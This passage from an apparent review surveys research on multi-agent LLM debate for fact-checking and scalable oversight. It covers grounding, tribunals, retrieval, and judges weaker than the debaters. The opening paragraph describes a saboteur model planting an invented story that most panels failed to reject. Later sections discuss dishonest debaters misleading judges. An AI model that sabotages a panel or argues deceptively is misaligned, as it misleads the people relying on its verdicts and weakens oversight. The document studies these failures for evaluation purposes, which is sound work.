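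As a panel loses facts, it may also become less able to reject a false one. In a test on news articles, a saboteur copy of GPT-4.1 held an invented story and argued for the opposite answer to the rest of the panel. The story appeared in 58.9 percent of the final outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognised every such story as false when it could read the whole article. When the story entered the discussion early, the panel had dropped it by the end in only 12.6 percent of cases. The paper also reports that the panel kept 19.3 percent of critical facts, compared with 46.5 percent without the saboteur, but the second figure is for Reddit posts. The figure for news articles was 32.2 percent, so the saboteur probably reduced retention by about half as much as the paper suggests.

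### Why a closed discussion cannot recover evidence

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, gives a mathematical reason why a panel that never rereads its evidence cannot get it back. The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let E be the evidence and Oₜ all the messages of round t. Then

I(E; Oₜ) = H(E) − H(E | Oₜ)

where H(E) is the uncertainty about the evidence before reading the messages, in bits, and H(E | Oₜ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

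Suppose a reader of the Norhaven discussion wants to know whether the water company changed its sampling and whether the university tested the same homes. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the two answers are independent, the reader has two bits of uncertainty. Messages that settle both questions carry two bits about the evidence, while messages that mention only the homes carry one.

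In a closed discussion, the models write each round's messages from the previous round's messages alone. The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, then says that

I(E; Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Oₜ)

The proof is short. The information in two successive rounds taken together can be split up in two ways:

I(E; Oₜ) + I(E; Oₜ₊₁ | Oₜ) = I(E; Oₜ₊₁) + I(E; Oₜ | Oₜ₊₁)

The term I(E; Oₜ₊₁ | Oₜ) measures how much the new messages reveal about the evidence to someone who has already read the old ones. In a closed discussion it is zero, because the models had only the old messages to draw on. The term I(E; Oₜ | Oₜ₊₁) cannot be negative, so I(E; Oₜ₊₁) cannot exceed I(E; Oₜ).

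If the models reread the evidence, their new messages can contain something that the old ones did not, and the inequality no longer holds. A model that rereads the company's sampling notes can mention the two-minute rule again, which brings the reader from one bit back to two, but it may also miss the rule a second time. Shin also proves that information never falls if each round keeps all the earlier text and adds to it, but a panel that does this has no lost information to recover.

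The theorem is correct, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It limits the total information held by the panel, so a single model can still gain a great deal from its peers. It doesn't predict how much information a panel will lose, and a panel that copied its messages word for word would lose none. It also doesn't establish anything about accuracy, because even a good verdict leaves out almost all of the evidence. A verdict with four possible labels carries at most two bits of information, however long the evidence is.

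Many real systems also don't meet the condition. Wan and colleagues' discussions do, but a panel whose prompt repeats the passages in each round does not. Shin extends the argument to models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, and predicts that longer reasoning will erode the evidence further. That prediction seems wrong for ordinary use, because the evidence stays in the prompt and the model can consult it at every step.

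### Testing whether reasons stay tied to the evidence

Shin tested sixteen procedures with GPT-4o on 300 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. A grounding score measured how well the written reasons matched the evidence. To compute it, software split each answer into atomic claims and compared each one with every passage. An atomic claim's score was its similarity, from 0 to 1, to the closest passage that implied it, or zero if no passage did. The answer's score was the average over its atomic claims.

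| Procedure | Correct verdicts (%) | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 58.8 | 0.349 |
| Debate, SocraSynth method | 48.1 | 0.213 |
| Debate, DebateCV method | 51.7 | 0.200 |
| Discussion ending in a majority vote | 53.6 | 0.006 |
| Self-questioning without rereading | 35.3 | 0.308 |
| Questioning with rereading | 48.2 | 0.343 |

The paper's main example is DebateCV, which kept 88 percent of the single answer's accuracy and lost 43 percent of its grounding. Accuracy fell by seven points, so "kept 88 percent" is a generous description. The majority vote's near-zero score is an artefact, because the software scored only the final verdict, which is about 30 characters long and contains no reasons to score.

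The scores also fit the theorem less well than they seem to. In the SocraSynth debates, the grounding score fell from 0.156 in the first round to 0.125 in the fourth, then rose slightly. But 0.156 is already less than half of the single answer's score, so most of the gap was there before the later rounds began. Perhaps models that write to win an argument cite less evidence from the start. Self-questioning without rereading is also closed, yet it scored 0.308.

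On 1,000 claims from FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia, the difference between SocraSynth and a single answer was only 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.12 on SciFact. The FEVER experiment cannot show whether rereading helps, because the model generated its own evidence instead of retrieving it.

The score also may not measure what a careful reader would call grounding. Shin had planned to compare it with human ratings, but the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was at most 0.018 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three people rated 200 SciFact answers from 1 to 5, and all three gave the same rating to only 4.5 percent of them. Shin concludes that such ratings are too unstable to serve as a standard. The instructions may also have been unclear, but in either case human ratings have not confirmed the score. FActScore, an established measure of factual precision,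 reversed the score's ranking and rated SocraSynth (0.59) above the single answer (0.32).

### Matching answers with different reasons

Models can also agree on a verdict while relying on different evidence. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three models that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One model's explanation is that the drug stimulates a receptor in the heart, another's is that it blocks a different receptor, and the third's is that it blocks an enzyme. The recommendation is right, but at least two of the explanations are wrong.

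To see how common such mismatches are, the researchers gave about 1,000 medical questions from two collections to three copies of Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from 2024. The copies answered alone and then discussed each question for one round. Among copies that had chosen the majority answer, software measured how similar their reasoning steps were and how often those steps contradicted each other.

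On the harder collection, MedThink-Bench, contradictions fell from 14.4 to 5.4 percent of the matched steps, and similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.769. Wang and Yang call it the consistency illusion when the copies contradict each other less but their reasons become less similar. On the other collection, MedQA, similarity fell by only 0.014. A smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 MedThink-Bench questions showed a larger effect.

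The fall in contradictions may not be real. The comparison leaves out questions on which no two copies agreed, and on MedQA the share of such questions rose from 0.4 percent before discussion to 15.2 percent after. If every omitted question counted as a full contradiction, the contradiction rate would be higher after discussion than for independent answers. The rise is odd because discussion made the panels studied by Shu and by Batra and colleagues far more unanimous. Some copies may have failed to communicate at all. In a sample of 100 MedThink-Bench questions, 5 percent of the copies that shared the majority answer gave no reasoning steps that the software could extract.

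Lower similarity is not always bad, either. Among the 50 least similar correct cases on MedQA, 23 involved different reasons that did not conflict. The paper classifies these as severe failures, but a fact-checker would usually welcome two separate reasons for a verdict. Better evidence of harm comes from MedThink-Bench, for which medical experts had written reasoning points. After discussion, the copies covered 8.6 percentage points fewer of these points than copies that had answered independently.

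### Longer debates and misleading passages

Keeping a passage in view does not help if the passage is wrong. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, tested this with judged debates on 600 factual questions. Half of the questions came with a correct passage. For the other half, the researchers altered the answer in the passage, for example by changing the year of a census from 2006 to 1966 or 2106. One debater defended the passage's answer and the other defended the model's answer from memory. The judge, a third copy of the same model, read the passage and the debate. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

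| Model | Correct passage, 1 round | Correct passage, 5 rounds | Altered passage, 1 round | Altered passage, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7 | 90.3 | 24.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 96.0 | 57.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55.7 | 97.0 | 26.3 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.7 | 99.3 | 50.3 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7 | 93.3 | 35.7 | 25.7 |

With more rounds, all five judges relied more on the passage, whether it was right or wrong. For GPT-4o, five rounds raised accuracy by 26 points on correct passages and lowered it by 12 on altered ones. The longer debate is therefore more accurate overall unless more than about two thirds of the passages are misleading. But it makes a wrong verdict more likely when the main source for a claim is false.

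Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell most on the subtlest alterations, from 46.7 percent after one round to 3.3 percent after five. On the most blatant ones, it fell only from 56.7 to 46.7 percent. The experiment does not show why. One debater could keep quoting a passage while the other had only the model's memory, so the passage may have looked better supported with each exchange, even though neither debater had added evidence for it.

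For GPT-4o, the extra rounds mostly undid the caution that a short debate had produced. Without debate, it answered 99.3 percent of the questions correctly when given the correct passage and 42.3 percent when given the altered one, close to its scores after five rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 43.0 percent correctly with altered passages and no debate, and did worse after five rounds.

Zhou and colleagues propose a debate in which the critic cannot see the passage and the judge decides only whether the passage is reasonable. If the judge rejects it, the system uses the model's answer from memory when the model is very confident, and otherwise abstains. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on altered passages to 54.5 percent while keeping it at 94.7 percent on correct ones. But the method depends on the model already knowing the answer. In tests without debate, models followed altered passages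 more than 70 percent of the time when they had little or no knowledge of the fact, even if the alteration was blatant. Models will often know little about recent events, so a second source is more useful than the model's memory for checking claims about them.

### What each remedy restores

A panel that rereads the sources can recover facts that have dropped out of its messages. In Shin's version, one role asks questions about the reasoning so far, and another answers them from newly retrieved passages without seeing the claim or the earlier reasoning. This brought the grounding score back to 98 percent of the single answer's, but accuracy stayed more than ten points below the single answer's, at 48.2 percent. About 90 percent of the runs stopped after one cycle of questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about long discussions. A simpler approach is to repeat the original passages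 in every prompt. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared list of evidence that the models update, but did not test one.

Requiring a named ground for each claim makes it easier to see what a verdict is based on. Wang and Yang had each copy state a claim, name the medical fact or guideline behind it, and then agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim from another copy. A copy could change its answer only if it found a better ground or an error in its own reasoning. In the Norhaven example, the dissenter would have to write something like: "Lead fell only from 8 to 7. Ground: the university survey of the same homes. I disagree with the figure of 4, because staff now run the tap first." The two-minute rule would be harder to drop from the discussion, because anyone who disagreed would have to answer it.

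With this format, similarity rose to about 0.91 on both collections, and the copies recovered 5.4 of the 8.6 points of expert reasoning that ordinary discussion had lost. Part of the rise in similarity comes from the shared template, though removing the labels reduced the effect by only 6 to 10 percent. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower with Qwen and 6 points lower with Llama, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

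When the copies named their grounds, conflicts between them also became easier to see. Among the 50 least similar correct cases on each collection, the number with contradictory premises rose from 2 to 12 on MedQA and from 1 to 15 on MedThink-Bench. This helps a human reviewer, who can look up a stated contradiction. But the copies took their grounds from memory, and nothing checked that those grounds were true. A fact-checking system could instead require quotations, which software can compare with the source.

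Masking instead hides earlier messages that appear faulty, so that the models do not build on them. This is attractive because, in the news discussions, later rounds rarely removed an invented story once it had entered the messages. But masking cannot restore a lost fact, and it needs some way to tell which messages are faulty. If the test is disagreement with the majority, masking will hide a dissenting model's messages even when that model is right.

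A faulty message may also contain the only remaining copy of a true claim. Suppose a model correctly writes that the company now runs the tap for two minutes before sampling, but wrongly adds that the university tested different homes. Hiding the whole message removes both claims. If the models can still read the sampling notes, one of them may find the two-minute rule again. In a closed discussion, where they can't read the notes, the rule is lost. A system should therefore check that every model still has the sources before it masks messages.

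## What goes wrong when models check real claims against evidence?

Unlike an exam question, a claim from a speech or a viral post may have no answer that anyone can establish yet, because the evidence is thin or contradictory. A fact-checking system has to be able to report that. The usual test is AVeriTeC, a dataset that Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos published in 2023, with claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, annotators wrote questions, answered them from web pages and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence, which includes cherry-picking. About 60 percent of the claims are labelled "refuted", so a program that always gave that verdict would be right that often.

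Models struggle most with the two neutral verdicts, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". According to Pavlíček and colleagues, the original baseline for the AVeriTeC dataset almost never recognised conflicting evidence, even when it had the annotators' own answers. In the second AVeriTeC competition, held at the FEVER workshop (2025), no system scored above 0.1 on either neutral verdict.

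A checker can support or refute a claim with one decisive passage, but has to consider all the passages together to conclude "not enough evidence." That conclusion also depends on how much proof the checker demands, and careful people can disagree about this. To conclude "conflicting evidence," a checker has to find evidence on both sides and rule out anything that would settle the matter. In the Norhaven example, the annual report and the university survey seem to conflict until the checker reads the sampling notes, which explain the difference. A model can also give a neutral verdict because it failed to weigh the evidence, and readers can't tell this from the verdict alone.

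### A moderator that avoids taking sides

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DebateCV, a judged debate for AVeriTeC claims. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini receive the same evidence, and one argues that the claim is true while the other argues that it is false. After each round, a moderator summarises the arguments and ends the debate if nothing new has come up. It then gives one of the four verdicts and justifies it.

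The table shows percent accuracy on 500 claims. Each model had no special training and either answered alone in a single call or moderated the debate.

| Model | Annotators' evidence, alone | Annotators' evidence, debate | Retrieved evidence, alone | Retrieved evidence, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 78.8 | 63.8 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8 | 74.6 | 62.8 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 53.8 |
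| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.0 | 61.4 | 62.6 | 54.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons. With retrieved evidence, three of the four moderators did worse than a program that always answers "refuted" would.

Many of the errors were unwarranted neutral verdicts. With Llama as moderator and retrieved evidence, the false positive rate was 25.0 percent for "not enough evidence" and 6.3 percent for "conflicting evidence". Accuracy was lower in longer debates. The moderator was right on 69 percent of the claims it settled after one round, 38 percent after two and 31 percent after three. Hard claims probably take longer to settle, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors.

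He and colleagues suspect a form of conformity, in which the moderator avoids contradicting either debater. The format may also contribute, because a debate with assigned sides produces an objection to every argument, however one-sided the evidence. A moderator that doesn't allow for this could easily conclude that neither side has proved its case.

To train a better moderator, the researchers ran debates on 3,068 other AVeriTeC claims. The untrained moderator got 936 of them wrong. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote a new justification that led from the debate to the annotators' verdict. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on these corrected examples and the debates the moderator had judged correctly. Llama's accuracy with retrieved evidence rose from 53.8 to 72.8 percent, and its two false positive rates fell to 0.4 and 1.1 percent. The corrected examples helped more than the others,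 raising accuracy to 70.8 percent when used alone, compared with 63.0 percent.

Much of this improvement doesn't require a debate. An existing system, HerO, scored 70.2 percent using the same Llama model, fine-tuned on the same claims to answer alone. The trained debate was 2.6 points better than HerO with this evidence, 3.0 points better with the annotators' evidence and 5.8 points better with evidence from another retrieval system. HerO calls the model once, whereas a debate calls it several times. A vote among several trained copies of HerO might close some of the gap, but the paper's voting baseline used untrained models.

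The low false positive rates also don't measure how often the moderator misses claims that lack evidence, which a fact-checker would want to know. A moderator that never gave a neutral verdict would have a false positive rate of zero and would miss every such claim.

Debate did correct some errors that single models made. One claim was that New Zealand's Abortion Act does not require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. Two single-model systems accepted it because legislators had rejected amendments that would have added such a duty. The debater arguing against the claim pointed out that the Act already contained the duty, which made the amendments redundant, and the trained moderator correctly answered "refuted". The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often debate corrects such errors.

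### The same evidence for every procedure

A system that searches for its own evidence can fail because it finds the wrong pages or because it misreads the right ones. Pavlíček and colleagues removed searching from the comparison by preparing a packet of evidence, usually eight passages, for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each packet mixed the annotators' answers for that claim with answers written for other claims on related topics. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted claims and 45 for each of the two neutral verdicts, so always giving the same answer would score at most 35 percent.

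They compared single judges and an independent vote with a procedure they call a Tribunal, which works as follows:

1. An advocate looks for the strongest case that the evidence allows, and a challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Each proposes findings, and a finding consists of exact quotations and a label, "supports" or "refutes".
2. Code checks that each quotation appears word for word in the passage it cites, and drops it if not.
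3. An auditor reads the quotations without seeing who proposed them or under which label. It decides whether they show the claim to be true, show it to be false, or do neither.
4. Code admits a finding if the auditor's reading matches the label, covers the whole claim and passes further rules, such as one on the dates of numerical comparisons.
5. Code derives the verdict from the admitted findings. If they all point one way, that is the verdict, and if they point both ways, the verdict is "conflicting evidence". If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

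This setup tests whether dividing the work among roles helps. It is not a debate in the usual sense, because the advocate and the challenger never read each other's findings.

In the next table, a decided verdict is any verdict except "not enough evidence".

| Procedure | Right, of 300 | Supported claims right, of 105 | Decided verdicts | Decided verdicts that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
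| Judge, Qwen3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 203 | 75 |
| Judge, Qwen3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 146 | 81 |
| Judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 159 | 76 |
| Judge, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 19 | 79 | 72 |
| Vote of five, Qwen3.5 9B | 196 | 74 | 212 | 77 |
| Tribunal, Qwen3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 69 | 166 | 78 |

With other models in some or all of the roles, the Tribunal was right on 153 to 164 claims. The researchers also combined it with the 9B judge, using the Tribunal's verdict whenever it reached one and the judge's otherwise. This combination was right on 195 claims.

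The procedures differ much more in how often they decide than in how often their decisions are right. The 27B judge answered "not enough evidence" on 151 claims, and the 9B judge on 93. One claim named two men who had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet described the attack and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge treated the missing names as a minor gap and answered "supported", which matched the annotators' label. The 27B judge answered "not enough evidence" because nothing in the packet linked those names to the event.

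The 27B judge arguably followed the prompt more faithfully, since the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim. The researchers had developed that prompt with the 9B model, and they ran compressed versions of all the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A different prompt might well reverse the models' ranking, so the result is poor evidence that larger models are worse at fact-checking. It shows that a model can lose credit for 30 of 300 claims largely because it applies a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did.

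The vote gained 3.3 points over the single 9B judge (95 percent interval 0.3 to 6.7) and used about 19,000 tokens per claim. The combination with the Tribunal gained 3.0 points (0 to 6.0) and used about 21,000. Both gains are small, given that the single judge and the vote, which differ only in the order of the passages and the number of readings, had different results on 8 percent of the claims, with one right and the other wrong. As in most comparisons of discussion with voting, the more elaborate procedure did not beat repeated independent answers that used a similar number of tokens.

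### Why the Tribunal abstains so often

With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal abstained on 132 of the 300 claims, including 63 that the single judge had got right. The researchers scored abstentions as "not enough evidence", so 34 of them were correct, but the Tribunal got none of the 45 conflicting claims right. That required admitting findings on both sides, which happened in only two of the 958 verdicts across all versions of the Tribunal.

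Most abstentions came from the auditor, which often classified a quotation as neither supporting nor refuting the claim. Some came from rules that were too rigid. One claim put tourism at 24 percent of Kenya's GDP, while the packet contained three figures between 8.2 and 10.9 percent. Three single judges refuted the claim, but all six versions of the Tribunal abstained. In one hearing, both proposers quoted all three figures and the auditor classified them as refuting the claim, but the code blocked the finding because the claim did not state a year.

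The auditor's model largely determined the outcome. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85 to 95 percent of the claims, even with different proposers. When the proposers were the same but the auditors differed in size, the Tribunals agreed on 72 to 75 percent. In effect, the Tribunal is a second judge that reads one quotation at a time, and it takes on the auditor's tendency to decide or abstain.

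Choosing an auditor from another developer did not make its errors more independent of the judge's. The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two sizes of Qwen had less similar errors than that pair. The largest gain came from adding a decisive auditor to a reluctant judge. When a Tribunal with the 9B auditor could overrule the 27B judge, correct verdicts rose from 156 to 186. The 9B judge alone also gave 186 correct verdicts, in less than half the time the 27B judge took.

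When allowed to overrule a judge, the Tribunal also replaced six to eight correct verdicts with wrong ones, depending on the models. These were about 4 to 5 percent of the verdicts the judge had right.

### When the evidence is missing

The researchers then removed the annotators' answers and left only passages written for other claims, so the models should usually have abstained. The 9B judge still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. The all-9B Tribunal gave a verdict on 38, and a version with the 27B auditor on 25.

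These verdicts matched the annotators' 63 to 81 percent of the time, so they were not random guesses. Some of the passages were probably relevant to the claim. The models may have known other answers from memory, and those verdicts could be right without being based on the evidence.

The 27B judge abstained more often both with and without the evidence. To see whether it also recognised missing evidence better, one can compare the two rates with a measure from signal detection theory,

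d′ = z(share decided with the evidence) − z(share decided without it)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The 9B judge decided on 67.7 and 14.3 percent of the claims, which gives a d′ of 1.5. The 27B judge decided on 48.7 and 7.0 percent, which gives 1.4. By this measure, the larger model was no better at telling the two situations apart, and merely set a higher bar in both. This is a rough comparison, because some of the complete packets also called for a neutral verdict.

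### What a quotation check can establish

In one case, the Tribunal checked the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" with the claim's evidence withheld. The packet included a passage about a prank website called React 365, the source of an unrelated statement. Both proposers quoted the passage accurately but said it refuted the claim, and the 9B auditor agreed that it identified the claim's source as a prank website. The Tribunal answered "refuted".

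Code can check that a quotation appears in the cited passage. This stops a model from inventing a source and lets a human reader find the passage quickly, but it cannot establish that the passage is about the claim or that the model has interpreted it correctly. Xu, Li and Sheng (2026) built a debate system called GAVEL, which requires debaters to tie each part of a claim to specific evidence and uses code to check their quotations and source identifiers. Pavlíček and colleagues report that Xu, Li and Sheng attach the same caveat to GAVEL.

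A relevant and accurate quotation can still mislead. In the Norhaven example, the fall from 8 to 4 micrograms would pass any check against the annual report, because the report does not mention the change in sampling that makes the fall misleading. Checking a quotation against its source also cannot establish whether the source is true, so a debater who accurately quotes an altered census date would pass.

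*Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested such matching on numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Checking only whether a number appeared in the source material accepted 87 to 95 percent of the claims whose number came from the wrong place or could not be found. A stricter check tested whether the number came from the result that the paper named. On a fresh sample, 95 percent of the claims it certified were correctly sourced, but it certified only 34 percent of all correctly sourced claims. The Tribunal's rules involve a similar trade-off, since requiring firmer proof leaves more true claims undecided.

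A system can also check the final text instead of each argument. The system in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) tests a debate's conclusion against a collection of evidence, allows a limited number of repairs, and reports a failure if the text still lacks support. This at least prevents a smooth summary from hiding an unresolved dispute. But the collection includes the debate transcript as well as the retrieved documents, so something a debater made up could count as support unless the system filters the transcript carefully.

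Nobody systematically checked whether the Tribunal's findings justified its correct verdicts. In an earlier test, the Tribunal was right on three claims that the single judge got wrong, but its reasoning was faulty on two of them. Its verdicts were right 77 to 81 percent of the time, so the share that were right for good reasons can be no higher than that.

### Discussing the same passages again

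Discussion can point models to a detail they overlooked, even when they all have the same passages. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested this with three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that acted as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. Each judged whether the evidence supported a claim, read the others' arguments and judged again. Fixed rules, mainly a majority vote, combined the verdicts.

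The correct answer for each claim was either "grounded" or "not grounded", which covered both refuted claims and those without enough evidence. The table shows percent accuracy on 1,950 examples, with each test split equally between the two answers. The single model was GPT-5 mini.

| Test | Single model | Panel | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, subtly edited Wikipedia facts | 76.8 | 85.3 | +8.5 |
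| Four Wikipedia claims joined into one | 48.5 | 50.5 | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth, answers based on retrieved text | 63.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 |
| HaluEval, answers to questions | 82.4 | 82.9 | +0.5 |
| WiCE, Wikipedia claims and their sources | 82.8 | 80.9 | −2.0 |
| SciFact, scientific claims | 81.3 | 76.9 | −4.4 |

The differences on VitaminC, the joined claims and SciFact are statistically reliable. On the joined claims, however, the panel was only as accurate as a coin flip, because it rejected almost all of them.

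None of these differences isolates the effect of discussion, because the single model was not the one used on the panel. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation. When a reasoning model replaced the single model as the reference, the panel scored 1.3 to 2.3 points below it on all three tests that were repeated, including VitaminC. Those comparisons are also hard to interpret. The reasoning model scored 90.9 percent on VitaminC, so a panel 1.3 points behind it must have scored 89.6 percent rather than its earlier 85.3, and something besides the reference must have changed.

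Measurements within the panel, which don't depend on the reference, suggest that the discussion added little. Ji represented each argument as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measured how far the second-round arguments were from everything in the first round. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means no difference. A short but decisive detail may hardly change this distance, so the result doesn't rule out useful additions in individual cases.

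The models' confidence barely predicted whether their verdicts were correct. In the second round, confidence had a correlation of 0.10 with correctness and 0.69 with the models' own first-round confidence. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58 percent of the time, slightly less often than verdicts with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

The roles didn't produce independent opinions either. The advocate's errors correlated with the expert's at 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the test. The sceptic's errors were more distinct on some tests, but the other two could outvote it.

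Rewriting the role prompts helped mainly by making the panel abstain less often. The best rewrite raised accuracy on 120 new examples from 53.3 to 59.2 percent. It corrected seven answers, all of them abstentions, which counted as errors. Another 49 examples stayed wrong under every prompt, and in 40 of these the evidence supported the claim.

### Searching while the debate runs

A new search can find a source that none of the models had. In *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025), the models debate whether to search again. One argues that the retrieved text is sufficient, another argues that it is not and proposes a better query, and a judge chooses between them. *Tool-MAD* (2026) gives one debater a fixed collection of documents and the other access to the live web. If they still disagree after the last round, a judge decides.

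The most detailed results come from Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026), in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate*. Their system, PROClaim, checks claims about COVID-19 against abstracts of medical papers. GPT-5 mini argues for the claim and DeepSeek-V3.2 argues against it. In each round, both name a gap in the evidence and propose a search to fill it. The system adds a new abstract d to the shared pool P only if

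1 − max cos(d, p) ≥ 0.20

where the maximum is over all abstracts p already in the pool, and cos measures how similar two texts are in meaning. This keeps near-duplicates out. The debaters later swap sides and argue the case again, and three other models vote on the verdict.

A panel of judges with less evidence can agree more and be wrong more often. On 120 claims, PROClaim was right 81.7 percent of the time with retrieval in each round and 74.2 percent of the time without it. Its judges agreed with one another more without the retrieval (0.60 compared with 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

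The 7.5-point difference amounts to nine claims, and retrieval may not explain all of it. The version without retrieval also lacked the rules for stopping a debate and allowed at most three rounds instead of ten. Three runs of the full system scored 95.0, 81.7 and 79.0 percent, so chance alone can shift the result by more than nine claims. A single call to GPT-5 mini, with ordinary retrieval before it answered, scored 85.8 percent, which was better than PROClaim did with an average of 211,000 tokens per claim.

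Its handling of uncertainty is a more serious problem for fact-checking. The test included only claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted, and Chowdhury and colleagues counted an "inconclusive" verdict as "supported", by analogy with the presumption of innocence. One of the three judges often answered "inconclusive" on supported claims, so the rule could turn those verdicts into correct answers. Outside the test, the rule would label a new rumour as supported because nobody had studied it yet.

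More searching also does little for a model that reads its sources badly. Before their study with fixed packets, Pavlíček and colleagues had Qwen3.5 9B judge 100 AVeriTeC claims from archived web pages. It was right on 50, while always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66. When they let it search once more and judge again, it was right on the same 50 claims.

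## Does debate help a weaker judge find the truth?

A judge may be weaker than the debaters because it has seen less evidence, or because it reasons less well about the same evidence. Debate has fairly consistently helped judges who had seen less evidence, but only some of those who had the same evidence as the debaters. Weaker reasoning is the harder case for oversight, since future AI systems may reason better than their judges as well as know more facts.

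### Quoting a text the judge cannot see

In the first experiments, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people debate questions about long texts from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, in front of human judges. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

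A year later, Michael and colleagues used the same dataset with strong human debaters, who could quote from a story that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer helped.

Khan and colleagues then got this design to work with language models. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated for three rounds about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. For each argument, the system wrote 16 drafts and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The judge saw only the debate, but software marked the quotations that appeared word for word in the story. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions with two options.

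| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 |
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 93 |

To see how far debate makes up for not having the story, Khan and colleagues divide the gain from debate by the gain from reading the story:

(accuracy with debate − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the story − unaided accuracy)

The model judge recovered (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62 percent, of the gap. People seem to have recovered nearly all of it, but the 89 percent figure comes from an earlier study with different readers.

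The human results come from 47 questions and 21 judges, whom the researchers had selected from 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their answers well. Every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered the questions correctly and found them unambiguous. So the experiment shows what careful judges can do when a clear answer exists, which is often not the case in fact-checking.

Much of the help probably came from the quotations rather than the arguing. The model judge did better when debaters could quote but not argue than when they could argue but not quote. Going beyond two rounds didn't help it. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had picked poor quotations. In the Norhaven example, a judge who has never seen the sampling notes would learn a great deal from one quotation of the two-minute rule, even if nobody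 argued about it.

Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a transcript. The judges' confidence did help indicate whether they were right. In debates that they only read, judges were at least 75 percent confident in 65 percent of their verdicts, and 94 percent of those confident verdicts were right.

### When the judge has the same evidence

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. On three tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. On the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions with images, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, argued both sides. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

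When the judges could not see the article, debate beat both consultancy and unaided answers for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves. A fact-checking system should therefore show its judge the sources when it can, rather than rely on debaters to relay them.

The gains largely disappeared on the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Compared with answering alone, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to use the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself that knew no more than it did. One modest gain among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps. However, these are old models, and they had probably been trained far more on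 answering questions than on judging debates.

The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Half were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use that information. Even if lies are easier to refute than to tell, as Irving and colleagues assume, the judge still has to recognise a good refutation. The other 12 debates concerned common misconceptions, and in six of them the question was ambiguous enough for the dishonest debater to reinterpret it.

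### How weak is consultancy as a comparison?

Debate beat consultancy even on the text tasks where nothing was hidden. But the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half of the time, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at the cases where it was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. The model's own choice was right on 88 percent of the questions with hidden articles, 84 percent of the other text questions and 71 percent of those with images.

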